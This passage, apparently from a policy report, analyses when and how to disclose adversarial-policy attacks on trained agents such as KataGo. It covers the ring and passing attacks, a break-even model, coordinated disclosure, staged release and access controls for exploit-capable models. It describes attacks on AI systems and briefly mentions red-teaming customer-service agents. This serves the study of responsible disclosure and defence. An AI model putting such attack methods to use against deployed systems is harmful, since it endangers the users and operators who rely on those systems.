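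Mitra and Ransbotham warn that poorer and less sophisticated groups may bear more of the harm from disclosure, and that its benefits shrink when the people responsible for protection are already overworked. A large company with its own reinforcement learning team could retrain a policy within weeks of reading about an attack, but a small firm that bought its policy from a supplier that has closed would have nobody to retrain it.

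Publishing the Go attack clearly led players to beat other programs with the ring trick. Nobody was harmed, and some of the players were testing the result, as researchers hope readers will. But a fraudster who read about an attack on a trading program would learn it just as easily.

### Partial fixes and slow updates

If a fix works completely, people who learn an attack from its publication are too late to use it. KataGo's retraining was only a partial fix, and Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a comparable case in physical security. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and replace the locks one by one. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

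Ablon and Bogart also question how much fixing a software flaw helps. If different people rarely find the same flaws, the reason may be that flaws are so plentiful that another is usually available. Disclosing and fixing one would then protect users only modestly. The many variants of the ring trick suggest that the same could be true of policies. Fixing one variant still has some value if the attacker needs another thousand GPU-days to find the next.

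Some deployed systems change slowly, which leaves users exposed after a fix exists. A separate RAND report on the cost of maintaining cyber weapons compared nine categories of product and found that minor software updates arrived every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. A trained policy that steers a machine is probably closer to an industrial control system, since its owner has to validate each change. People who have downloaded a policy may never update it. Ablon and Bogart compare software flaws of this kind to zombies because they are gone from the newest version but still usable against old ones.

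Slow updating is a reason not to publish an attack early, but it is also a reason to tell the developer soon, because the fix will take a long time to reach everyone. If a machine will run the same policy for ten years, an outsider has ten years to find the same weakness, and the figures for software suggest that rediscovery is a serious possibility over that period.

### A decision that nobody can reverse

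Publication cannot be undone, so a researcher has a reason to delay it whenever they expect to learn something useful in the meantime, such as whether a fix works. Waiting carries some risk because, as Mitra and Ransbotham point out, information is hard to keep secret once anyone else has it. The method could leak through students who change jobs or reviewers who read drafts.

Irreversibility matters more when several groups hold the same result. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider people who all want the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because only one person has to overestimate its benefits. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder is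 likely to have overvalued the item.

Suppose that ten groups have discovered the same attack method, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each group has a 10% chance of judging otherwise. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

If many groups independently decide whether to publish an attack method that should be withheld, at least one will probably publish it, even if each group judges correctly nine times out of ten. Bostrom and colleagues argue for a "principle of conformity", under which each group should give weight to what the others would decide rather than act only on its own view. A group might, for example, ask others in the field before publishing and take it seriously if most are reluctant.

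The argument is weaker for researchers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences, because they do not judge independently. If all ten groups made the same mistakes at the same time, the chance of publication would be 10%, as for a single group. Conformity can also suppress useful work, since a dissenter is sometimes right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle.

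### A small model of the choice

The arguments so far pull in different directions, and a model can show how strong each would have to be. The following one is original to this report and deliberately simple. It counts successful attacks on one deployed policy over a period of $H$ months. Attackers make a constant number of attempts each month, $a$. An attempt succeeds with probability $p_0$ before a fix and $p_1$ after it. The developer needs $T$ months to install the fix and does nothing without notice. Publication multiplies the number of attempts by $r$ from that moment on. The expected number of successful attacks is then:

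- with silence, $a\,p_0H$;
- with immediate publication, $a\,r\,[p_0T + p_1(H-T)]$;
- with private notice and publication once the fix is in place, $a\,[p_0T + r\,p_1(H-T)]$;
- with private notice and no publication, $a\,[p_0T + p_1(H-T)]$.

Immediate publication leads to fewer successful attacks than silence if

$$r < \frac{p_0H}{p_0T + p_1(H-T)},$$

and publication after an embargo does so if $r < p_0/p_1$.

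In the KataGo results, the ring attacker won 97% of games at 4,096 visits before the fix, and a retrained attacker won 47% after it, so $p_0 = 0.97$ and $p_1 = 0.47$. About a month and a half passed between the first version of the paper, in November 2022, and the start of retraining, so $T = 1.5$. A two-year period gives $H = 24$. With these values, immediate publication is better than silence if it multiplies the number of attempts by less than 1.9. For publication after an embargo, the limit is 2.1.

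With one attempt a month, the expected numbers of successful attacks over the two years are as follows.

| Choice | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.5$ | $r = 2$ | $r = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Immediate publication | 12.0 | 18.0 | 24.1 | 36.1 |
| Publication after an embargo | 12.0 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 33.2 |
| Private notice only | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The embargo prevents little harm here because it lasts six weeks out of two years, and most of the harm comes afterwards, from attacks the fix fails to stop.

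These limits depend on uncertain inputs. The network that lost 47% of its games dates from 17 May 2023, about six and a half months after the paper first appeared. If the fix is assumed to have taken that whole time, the limit for immediate publication falls from 1.9 to 1.6 and the other stays the same. The value of $p_1$ matters much more. It describes an attacker trained for another 1,155 GPU-days. If most attackers only copy what they have read and succeed 5% of the time against the fixed policy, the limits rise to about 9 and 19. If the fix does nothing, both limits are 1, so any increase in attempts makes publication worse than withholding the method.

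The value of $r$ is the hardest to estimate, and sometimes it is meaningless. If nobody was attacking the policy before publication, as seems to have been true of KataGo, there are no attempts for $r$ to multiply. Withholding the method then does no harm until somebody rediscovers the weakness, so the choice depends on how soon that will happen.

### What could still justify publishing

In the model, private notice alone leads to the fewest successful attacks whenever $r$ is greater than 1. An argument for publishing must therefore rely on something the model omits, and some of these omissions can be quantified with the same KataGo figures.

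Private notice does not help if the developer ignores it or if nobody knows whom to notify. Suppose half of the affected developers would act on a private message, while all would act after publication. Private notice then leads to 17.7 successful attacks per policy on average, and immediate publication does better if $r$ is below about 1.5. If no developer can be reached, silence is the only alternative to publication, so the original limit of 1.9 applies. The drone attacker has one known maker, but a general attack method is likely to affect developers the researcher has never heard of.

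Publicity may also make developers work faster. If it shortens the time to a fix by a factor of 2.5, in line with the result of Arora and colleagues, $T$ would be 3.75 under private notice and 1.5 under publication. Even then, immediate publication is better than private notice only if it raises the number of attempts by less than about 9%, because speed has little value when the fix is this weak. If attackers succeeded only 5% of the time after the fix, publication would be better as long as it raised attempts by less than about 80%. Public pressure is therefore a better reason to publish when developers can repair the weakness effectively.

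Better defences could outweigh more attempts, but only if they were much better. Publication after an embargo matches private notice only if the research that follows divides $p_1$ by $r$. With twice as many attempts, an attacker's success rate would have to fall from 47% to 23.5% from the day of publication, and research rarely improves defences that quickly. However, the benefit might reach every policy of the same type and last well beyond two years, while the model counts attacks on a single policy. A method that teaches researchers something about how policies fail could produce such a benefit. The faster trainer that finds nothing new could help by making adversarial training faster. Publishing the drone attacker's weights would add very little to what the maker could learn from a private copy.

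## Telling the affected developer first

Someone who finds a weakness in a policy can follow coordinated disclosure, a software security procedure in which the finder tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The security field has about thirty years' experience with such procedures, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). The procedure works best when the weakness belongs to a product with a known maker and the maker can remove it, but either condition can fail with learned policies.

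### The steps and the deadlines

Suppose a customer discovers that the draughts app always blunders after a certain opening. He tells the company the opening, which version of the app he used and how often the trick works, and encloses some games so that the company can reproduce the blunder. The company confirms the problem and estimates how long a fix will take, and the two sides agree on a date. On that day the company releases a new version and the customer publishes his account, so that users learn why they should update.

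A coordinator can help if the researcher and the developer have trouble finding or trusting each other. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, does this for software flaws. It can find the right person at a company, check whether a report is sound, and tell several developers at once if their products share a flaw.

If the company doesn't answer, the finder can try other addresses and ask a coordinator for help, but the deadline still runs from the first report. When it passes, the finder publishes anyway, usually with advice on how users can protect themselves. Without a deadline, a company could keep a flaw secret forever by ignoring reports.

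CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists, although it allows exceptions. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw. If the fix arrives in time, the team holds back the technical details for another 30 days while users install it. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the developer gets seven days.

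AI systems that find software flaws have begun to affect disclosure policies. OpenAI, whose models find flaws in other people's code, published a policy in June 2025 with no fixed deadline by default. It expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which could take longer to fix. A month later, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. Google's AI flaw-finder, Big Sleep, joined the trial, but Project Zero's main aim was to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products and are often slow to pass on fixes.

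### What happened with KataGo

In November 2022, Wang and colleagues published the first version of their paper on attacking KataGo, together with their code. That version described only the passing attack.

The researchers probably did not warn KataGo's developer, David Wu, before publishing the attack. The paper's acknowledgements thank three people for feedback and Go analysis, but not Wu. A later version quotes private correspondence with him and says that the first defence came after publication. The researchers may have sent him an earlier message that nobody has mentioned, but the known sequence suggests that Wu heard about the attack when everyone else did.

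Little harm came of this. A commenter on *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs*, an online discussion of the paper, reported second-hand from a Go programmers' chat server that Wu was untroubled, because the attack arose only in artificial situations and search stopped it. One of the paper's authors replied that the exploit was genuine and that the team was working on attacks that did not depend on the rules for ending a game.

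The ring attack soon followed. *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a Go forum thread, records what happened next. On 27 November a discussion began on KataGo's GitHub page about the paper and people's attempts to copy the attacks. Another began on 16 December, around when Wu started adding ring positions, but not passing positions, to KataGo's training. Since the ring attack was not in the first version of the paper, he must have reacted to it in less than the six weeks assumed in the break-even model. A shorter time would hardly change the model's results.

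Wu was also better prepared than most developers would be, because he had tested other Go programs on rings of stones a couple of years earlier. The attack showed that an opponent could deliberately create such positions.

The forum thread shows how slowly a learned policy can absorb a fix. A poster who appears to be Wu explained that KataGo had to learn the last steps of punishing a ring, such as continuing to fill its liberties, before it could recognise the moves that lead up to them. After about 22 new networks, it was just beginning to detect the right move in one of the harder test positions. In another report from the same period, KataGo's probability for a correct move rose from 2% to 7.8% over three successive networks.

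It is hard to tell when a fix like this is finished. The May 2023 network came five months after retraining began, and it still lost many games to a retrained attacker. A 45-day or 90-day deadline would have passed by then. For a learned policy, a deadline can set when the finder publishes, but expecting the weakness to be gone by that date would be optimistic.

Not everyone got the improved networks, either. One user on the forum had installed KataGo in February 2020 and never updated it, because it was good enough for his own games. Others preferred small networks, which use less energy, but the user who appears to be Wu said that the smaller networks all predated any of his training on blind spots. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread on another Go forum, a player replying to RobertJasiek supposed that the copies of KataGo on the KGS server also still lacked the fix.

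The second round of attacks followed the usual order more closely. Wu added positions from the new attackers' games to KataGo's training in February 2024, about four months before Tseng and colleagues published their paper in June. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu says he also gave some feedback on an earlier draft. He and the researchers had already been in contact, which must have made it easier to tell him privately.

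### Four differences from ordinary software

In *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argue that disclosure has to change for machine learning because its weaknesses differ from ordinary software flaws in four ways. The attack on KataGo came after they wrote, so it is a fair test of their argument.

Lohn and Hoffman expect fixes to be partial and expensive. In a competition to make image classifiers resistant to small changes in their inputs, the winning entry trained on over a billion additional images, and its accuracy on normal images fell from 79% to 62%. Attacks still succeeded more than half the time. Lohn and Hoffman also report that OpenAI once found a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 and decided fixing it was not worth the estimated $4.6 million needed to retrain the model.

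KataGo is an example of this. *Early adversarial training*, from FAR AI, the research group behind much of this work, reports that after the first retraining the attacker moved its ring from a corner of the board to the middle of one side and started winning again. Even the rule that stopped the passing attack had a drawback, because it made KataGo keep playing long after the result was clear, which a human opponent would find tiresome. Wang and colleagues found that games against the attacker grew from an average of 95 moves to 421, about twice the length of a professional game.

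Lohn and Hoffman also point out that many systems will stay vulnerable because the developer cannot remove a known weakness or decides that doing so would cost too much. They compare such systems to old software that its maker no longer supports. The British government does not disclose flaws in unsupported software, or in software it considers "vulnerable-by-design", because it sees no benefit in fixing one flaw among many. If governments applied the same reasoning to machine learning, the owners of many systems would not be told about the risks they were taking.

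A weakness may also be specific to one user's model. A phone that learns its owner's face may have a weakness that no other phone has, so the maker cannot judge every phone by testing one. This problem applies less to deployed policies, because a company that sells a frozen policy sells every customer the same weaknesses, and the ring trick even works on programs from different developers. But it would apply to a warehouse robot that kept learning after delivery, since each warehouse would end up with a slightly different policy.

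Lohn and Hoffman say that example attacks on machine learning are less useful in practice than they look in the laboratory. A painted pattern might hide a missile launcher from an image classifier, for instance, but the disguise fails if the classifier recognises the launcher in even one frame of video.

The evidence from KataGo is mixed on whether people can copy these attacks by hand. Wang and colleagues had limited success copying the passing attack. It worked only when they turned on a setting that makes KataGo pass more readily, which was off in all their other experiments. FAR AI reports that one of the attacks on the December 2023 network is difficult for people to learn, and that copying it takes more precision the more KataGo searches.

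The exception is the ring trick, which a strong amateur used to win nearly every game against a leading bot on a public server. In the thread with RobertJasiek, a player mentions that someone ranked 5 kyu, an ordinary club level, also reported a success. This is one unverified report, but it suggests that many more players may be able to use the trick than the experts who first copied it.

An example attack's usefulness therefore seems to depend on whether people can understand what it does. A developer who receives one should check this early, perhaps by asking a good player to imitate the attack. If the player succeeds, keeping the attacker's weights private will offer little protection once anyone has described the attack.

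### Informing users and supplying working examples

Because of these differences, Lohn and Hoffman advise the finder to also inform the system's users when the developer can do little about a weakness, since users have to decide where to rely on the system. They also advise that disclosures include a working example of the attack more often than they do for ordinary software.

They argue for working examples partly because owners may need them to check their systems. The owner of an ordinary program can look up its version number to see whether it has the flaw, but the owner of a machine learning system may have to try the attack. For a policy, this means playing a trained attacker against it. A company with twenty robots could do this in a simulator and learn within a day whether its settings made the robots safer or less safe than those in the finder's report.

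Lohn and Hoffman also consider the risk acceptable because the examples are rarely much use to criminals. The ring trick makes this part of their argument look too general. It holds for an attacker that defeats one network at one setting, but releasing a trick that people can copy may give away the whole attack. The developer should get the working example in either case, because retraining requires the games. Whether users should get it too depends on how many of them could run it and how much damage a leak would do.

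Telling users privately is possible only if somebody knows who they are. The maker of a warehouse robot can call every customer, but someone outside the company who found the attack could not. Nobody has a list of the people who have downloaded KataGo, so a notice that reached all of them would have to be public.

### How a car maker replied

Makers of self-driving systems have received reports of related attacks, which alter the car's visual input. In March 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab published an attack on Tesla's Autopilot. According to CERT/CC, stickers on the road made the car change lanes on a closed course. The same report described an ordinary hacking attack that let the researchers steer the car.

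Tesla said it had already fixed the hacking flaw through software updates in 2017 and 2018. It did not consider the stickers a realistic concern, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be prepared to do so.

This is the shift from vendor to user that Lohn and Hoffman predict. It may be a fair answer for a car with an attentive driver, but a driver who has never heard of the attack has no particular reason to watch for stickers. It doesn't work for a driverless car.

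Tesla's reply also partly resembles the one attributed to Wu, who reportedly thought that the passing attack arose only in artificial situations. Developers are likely to say this often about adversarial policies, because an agent trained to cause failures creates situations that ordinary users rarely do. The useful response is to show that someone could create the situation outside the laboratory and would gain from it. Wang and colleagues' ring attack met the first condition, and Wu began retraining within weeks.

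### A flaw with nobody in particular to tell

A researcher who finds that a draughts app blunders after a certain opening can tell the app's maker. But there is no single developer to tell about a new method of training attackers, because it may work against any frozen policy, including policies that do not exist yet.

CERT/CC dealt with a similar problem in March 2020, when it published note VU#425163. The note concerns classifiers trained by gradient descent. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into categories. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, repeatedly changes the weights in whatever direction most reduces the program's errors. According to CERT/CC, an attacker who can influence the input of such a classifier can make it give any answer the attacker likes. The attacker's input $x'$ differs from an ordinary input $x$ by less than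 a small amount $\varepsilon$, yet the classifier gives it a different label. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, finding such an input took between a few seconds and several weeks on ordinary computers.

CERT/CC calls this a vulnerability in the algorithm. It notified no vendors because the note does not describe any particular product. It could hardly have listed the affected vendors anyway, since companies tend not to reveal which algorithms they use. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommends adversarial training, which makes attacks harder but does not guarantee safety, and ordinary security measures around the classifier. The note's severity scores are all 0, but CERT/CC did not define the details that normally determine such scores.

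There was no embargo because researchers had been publishing on the problem for years. The note was useful mainly as a warning in a form that security departments were used to. A similar note about adversarial policies could say that any frozen policy may have weaknesses of this kind, and that its owner should have someone train an attacker against it before relying on it. It would help buyers of policies more than builders, who can be expected to know the research.

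A researcher with a new method can still give private notice of what the method finds. Suppose that it defeats policies from twelve developers. The researcher can report each weakness to the developer concerned and postpone the paper. But waiting until all twelve have a fix could take very long. If each developer independently has an 80% chance of finishing within 90 days, the chance that all of them do is

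$$0.8^{12} \approx 0.07.$$

So the researcher has to choose a date in advance and accept that some of the twelve will not be ready. Developers whose policies the researcher never tested will get no private warning, only the published paper.

The weakness to rings lies between these cases, because it affects several Go programs from different developers. Telling only Wu would have protected KataGo's users but not those of Leela Zero or FineArt. Coordinators have long dealt with this kind of problem, since the same faulty code often appears in dozens of products.

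### New routes for reports

The existing system for reporting software vulnerabilities may not quite suit flaws in a learned policy. The main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE. According to Cattell and colleagues, its first entry for a problem caused by a machine learning model concerned Proofpoint's email filter. An attacker could use the filter's scores to train a copy of it, and the remedy was to reveal less information. A way to get past Cylance's malware detector received a note from CERT/CC but no CVE entry. Cattell and colleagues conclude that the system has little precedent for judging such cases.

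They therefore propose a parallel procedure, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. It replaces "vulnerability" with the broader term "flaw", meaning any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. The developer would first have to document this intent and scope. The scope could later grow to include other common uses of the model. An automated check would test whether a reported flaw could be reproduced, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

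Some commenters considered KataGo's loss to the passing attack a technicality, since players under ordinary human rules would have agreed that KataGo had won. The researchers answered that KataGo loses under the rules it was trained and configured to use. Nobody had written down whether KataGo was supposed to withstand a hostile opponent when it played without search, so neither side could appeal to a standard. Documenting this would have helped, although a developer could also escape responsibility by narrowly defining the conditions the system is meant to withstand.

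Adversarial policies suit the automated check fairly well. Cattell and colleagues observe that reporting one missed spam message is of little use, because everybody expects a spam filter to make some mistakes, but that an easy procedure for evading the filter is worth reporting. A trained attacker is such a procedure, and the developer can run it for 1,000 games and count the losses. If the policy runs on the developer's own server, the finder should also save the games and their dates, because the developer may replace the policy without notice, and then nobody can reproduce the result.

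Another obstacle is knowing where to send a report. FLARE-AI, a website that opened in 2026, offers a form that anyone can fill in. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the site turns the answers into a standard report that software can read, and the user chooses where to send it. The options include developers, government agencies, incident databases and CERT/CC. Specialists at CERT/CC review the reports they receive and arrange disclosure with all the affected companies if they think it warranted.

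Lauren McIlvenny, who works at the university's Software Engineering Institute and advised the project, says people who find a flaw in one system usually do not check whether other vendors' systems share it. FLARE-AI could help with a weakness such as the ring trick, where the finder knows of one affected program and the coordinator can look for others. It would help less with a new attack method, since the coordinator would face the same difficulty as with VU#425163. The university also mentions recent U.S. federal initiatives that call for better coordination in this area, including a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity.

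### What the law requires of developers

Disclosure used to depend largely on goodwill, but governments have begun to require parts of it. Cattell and colleagues note that US civilian agencies must have a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, and that the US Food and Drug Administration expects the same of medical device makers.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. It covers most products sold in the EU that contain software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and send more details within 72 hours. They must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. From December 2027, they must also have a coordinated disclosure policy, provide an address for reports, and deal with vulnerabilities without delay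 for as long as they support the product.

The act would apply to a warehouse robot or a draughts app that a company sells. It does not apply to cars, which have their own rules, and it largely exempts free software that nobody offers commercially, which probably includes KataGo. It is also unclear whether a weakness to an adversarial policy would count as a vulnerability. The act is aimed at cyber threats, and an opponent who only makes legal moves, or a person who lies down in front of a robot, would be an unusual example of one.

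Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is more relevant. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient to outsiders who exploit their weaknesses to change how they behave, and it specifically mentions inputs designed to make a model err. An adversarial policy produces such inputs through its actions, so a developer of a high-risk system would be unwise to ignore one. But the requirement does not apply yet, and it sets no deadline for answering someone who reports a weakness.

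All these duties concern particular products or systems. If a researcher publishes a more efficient way to train attackers, no manufacturer has to report anything under the Cyber Resilience Act until somebody uses the method to exploit a weakness in one of its products.

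## Releasing a method in stages

A researcher can release a new attack method in stages, giving out parts of the work at different times or to different people. For example, the customer who found the draughts app's blunder could tell the company everything today, tell the public next week that the app has a weakness, and post the winning opening once most people have updated.

Under a plain embargo, the researcher tells only the developer about the method until an agreed date, then publishes everything at once. A staged release can continue past that date, as when Google's Project Zero holds back technical details for 30 days after a fix. It becomes permanent secrecy if the researcher keeps postponing the last stage, so the plan should include dates from the start.

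### What an attack paper can release

The table lists what researchers can publish about an attack and who can use it.

| Part | What an attacker gets | What a developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| The claim that a weakness exists | A reason to look, and some assurance of finding it | A reason to test the policy and warn its users |
| The description of the method | Enough to rebuild it, given skill and time | The same, and ideas for defences |
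| The code | A working method for many victims, which still needs computing time and access | A test for the developer's own policies, and a source of attacks to train against |
| The trained attacker | An attack that works at once on one victim | A quick check of that victim, and as many example games as the developer wants |
| The recorded games | A trick to copy by hand, if people can understand it | Positions for retraining, and signs for supervisors to watch for |

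Even the bare claim is of some use to an attacker. Someone deciding whether to spend $53,400 on training can learn from it that the attack is likely to win.

If a researcher withholds the trained attacker, outsiders have to train their own. This protects a victim if training an attacker against it takes a lot of compute, but does little for one that takes little compute to attack, such as KataGo without search. Withholding the attacker protects the victim even less if the researcher also publishes a way to train one with less compute.

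It is harder to decide when to release recorded games. A video of a simulated humanoid writhing on the floor is nearly useless to a human cheat, whereas a few games showing the ring trick can teach it to a strong Go player. Programs can learn from recordings too, but the fast attack by He and colleagues used thousands of them. A researcher might therefore publish a few games and send the full archive only to the developer. This makes sense only if the attack is hard for a person to imitate, since a human cheat may need only those few games.

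Wang and colleagues did not separate these parts when they published their first KataGo paper together with its code.

### GPT-2

The best-known staged release in AI was that of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the largest, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

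*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the nine months. Its staff watched online forums for signs of misuse, and four outside institutions studied the risks. Some of these partners signed an agreement to send OpenAI an update every four weeks and a copy of any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could forbid publication, but only on safety grounds.

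The staff found people discussing misuse on public forums but found no direct misuse. Those people seemed to have little technical understanding, and their interest had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to press coverage of the announcement. OpenAI's own publicity thus seems to have created a minor attention hazard.

They concluded that staged release mainly affects attackers of low and moderate skill. They also thought that OpenAI could no longer rely on keeping the largest version secret, because a motivated group could build its own using the published description and smaller models. Students were already doing so. One at the Technical University of Munich planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it was possible.

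The Brown group's release came three months before OpenAI released its largest version, which is a strong practical argument against OpenAI's plan. But the lack of visible misuse doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI's monitoring could also have missed misuse by skilled groups such as intelligence agencies.

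OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, smallest first, but an attack method has no obvious equivalent. The closest option is probably to release attackers that beat only old versions of a victim policy, which gives other researchers something to study. This is safe only if the new versions no longer have the same weakness.

### Controlling access

Solaiman later described release as a gradient with six levels. A model can be fully closed, released gradually, available on its developer's website, available to other programs through a cloud service, downloadable, or fully open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that staged releases have no standard length and that research on a system's social effects can take weeks, months or years. Leaks can cut a stage short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing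 the weights, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues that developers can let people use an AI system without giving them a copy. Under structured access, the developer controls what users can do and tries to stop them from modifying or reverse-engineering the system. This works best through a cloud service, where the developer keeps the weights.

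A researcher could do the same with a trained attacker. The owner of a robot would connect its policy to the researcher's server, the attacker would play 1,000 rounds against it, and the owner would learn how often the policy failed. The researcher would have to decide whether to return the recordings as well. The owner needs them for retraining, but a fraudster who had bought the same robot could submit its policy and study the recordings too. The researcher would therefore need some way to check who was submitting a policy.

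Structured access doesn't work for an idea. OpenAI can close an account, but a researcher cannot make readers forget how a training method works.

### Attacks on customer-service agents

Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, applied staged release to an attack on customer-service agents, which are language-model programs that must follow a company's rules. According to their disclosure statement, they will leave the attack's implementation details out of the public release but share them on request with trusted parties the attack may affect. In a footnote, they promise to release the code and data after coordinated disclosure.

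This plan separates the claim from the working attack, and companies that need the details can ask for them, but they have to hear about the paper first. The statement leaves out who counts as trusted, who decides, and when coordinated disclosure ends. A general attack on customer-service agents could affect thousands of companies, and a small research team would struggle to check them all.

### Models that find software flaws

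AI companies now use staged access for models that are good at hacking. OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (2026). It defines this level as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely with safeguards, but to give its advanced hacking functions first to a small group of testers and then to approved security workers through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

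Daybreak also has a higher tier, Red, for people whose authorised work includes developing attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes controls that include identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal declarations. It also reports an internal test of advanced hacking requests. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them under ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95%. Blue access therefore made almost no difference for this kind of work, although OpenAI says it helps with more routine defence.

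In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a version of Astra trained for security research. Selected Red customers received it first, and the rest were to get it over the following weeks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to around 50 organisations (Dataconomy, 2026).

These companies have an advantage over someone publishing an attack method, because they can watch how customers use a model, tighten its safeguards and withdraw access. They can also afford to employ people to review applications.

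### How staged releases fail

#### Somebody rebuilds the missing part

Suppose that a researcher publishes a description of a method and releases the code $D$ days later. A reader who can rebuild the code from the description in $R$ days has to wait

$$\min(D, R)$$

days for a working version. If rebuilding takes 30 days, withholding the code for three months delays this reader by 30 days, and withholding it for a year does no better. Only people who cannot rebuild the method wait the full time. They include defenders, such as a small robot company without a research team.

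AI tools that write code are probably shortening $R$. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) says the internet company Akamai complained that a researcher had reconstructed a software bug called php2shell and published the result before a patch existed. Attempts to exploit the bug began before most administrators knew about it. Hackaday estimates that, with AI tools, turning published details into a working exploit now takes hours. Attacking a reinforcement learning policy may take longer, because attackers who have rebuilt the method must still train an adversarial policy.

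#### Nobody can check the results

Win rates for the 2019 attack method differ widely between papers, even though its code is public. Without code, readers would find it even harder to tell whether a difference came from the method, the victim policies or a mistake. A developer might also spend months defending against an attack that works only in its inventors' set-up.

The researcher can reduce this problem by asking another group to rerun the experiments before publication and report what it finds. Readers can then trust the main result, but they still can't build on it.

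#### Friends and large companies go first

In 2014, a few companies learned early about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. According to Hackaday, they advertised that they were already safe, while the makers of Linux operating systems were caught unprepared. A robot company with early access to an attack method could likewise fix its own product and publicise its rivals' failures.

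Outsiders cannot judge whether access is fair if they don't know who has it. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that Astra's testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organisations. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* later named some of the public bodies using the company's cyber models, including NATO's communications agency and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services, which should help defenders who couldn't otherwise pay. Few university researchers could offer similar support, but they can publish their criteria for access and a list of recipients.

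#### Nobody is equipped to vet requests

Max Justicz, who runs the technical side of a robotics start-up and looks for security flaws as a hobby, joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. Fernholz writes in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Justicz then used the model to find, in two hours, a flaw that could let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular operating system. He reported the flaw, and the software's maintainers fixed it.

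A driving licence shows who somebody is but is little evidence of what they intend to do. Yet a stricter check, such as requiring a job in computer security, might have kept Justicz out. A researcher releasing an attack on a policy can ask for more relevant evidence that the applicant develops or operates a policy the method could affect.

Solaiman and colleagues suggest vetting people once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, as already happens with some genetic data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators, rather than developers, run the access tiers. Either arrangement would spare researchers from vetting strangers, but no regulator currently does this vetting for attacks on reinforcement learning policies. A coordinator such as CERT/CC would be more realistic for now.

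Even with good vetting, the material is more likely to leak as more defenders receive it. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is 33% with 20 recipients and 64% with 50.

#### The last stage never comes

A researcher who withholds code until it seems safe may never release it, because someone can always imagine a new misuse. OpenAI told Fortune it would expand access to Astra once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". Perhaps a company can judge this by monitoring use every day, but a student who has moved to another job can't. A university project should set a date for each stage and name somebody who will carry out the plan if the researchers don't.

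### A tenfold cheaper trainer and a warehouse robot

Suppose that researchers find a way to train attackers at a tenth of the previous cost. They test it in open simulators, on policies that nobody relies on, and on one commercial product, a warehouse robot. The trained attacker controls a small cart whose movements make the robot drive into shelves. Finding this weakness would have cost $50,000 with the old method and cost $5,000 with the new one. (All the numbers here are invented.)

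The researchers do better to hold the whole paper for 90 days than to publish the simulator results immediately and keep only the robot's weakness private. The code that attacks simulated robots can also attack the real product's policy, so anyone with $5,000 and a copy of that policy could use it to find the weakness before the maker had fixed it. After the 90 days, the researchers can release the parts as follows.

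| Part | The robot's maker | Other developers who apply | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the robot has a weakness | Day 0 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
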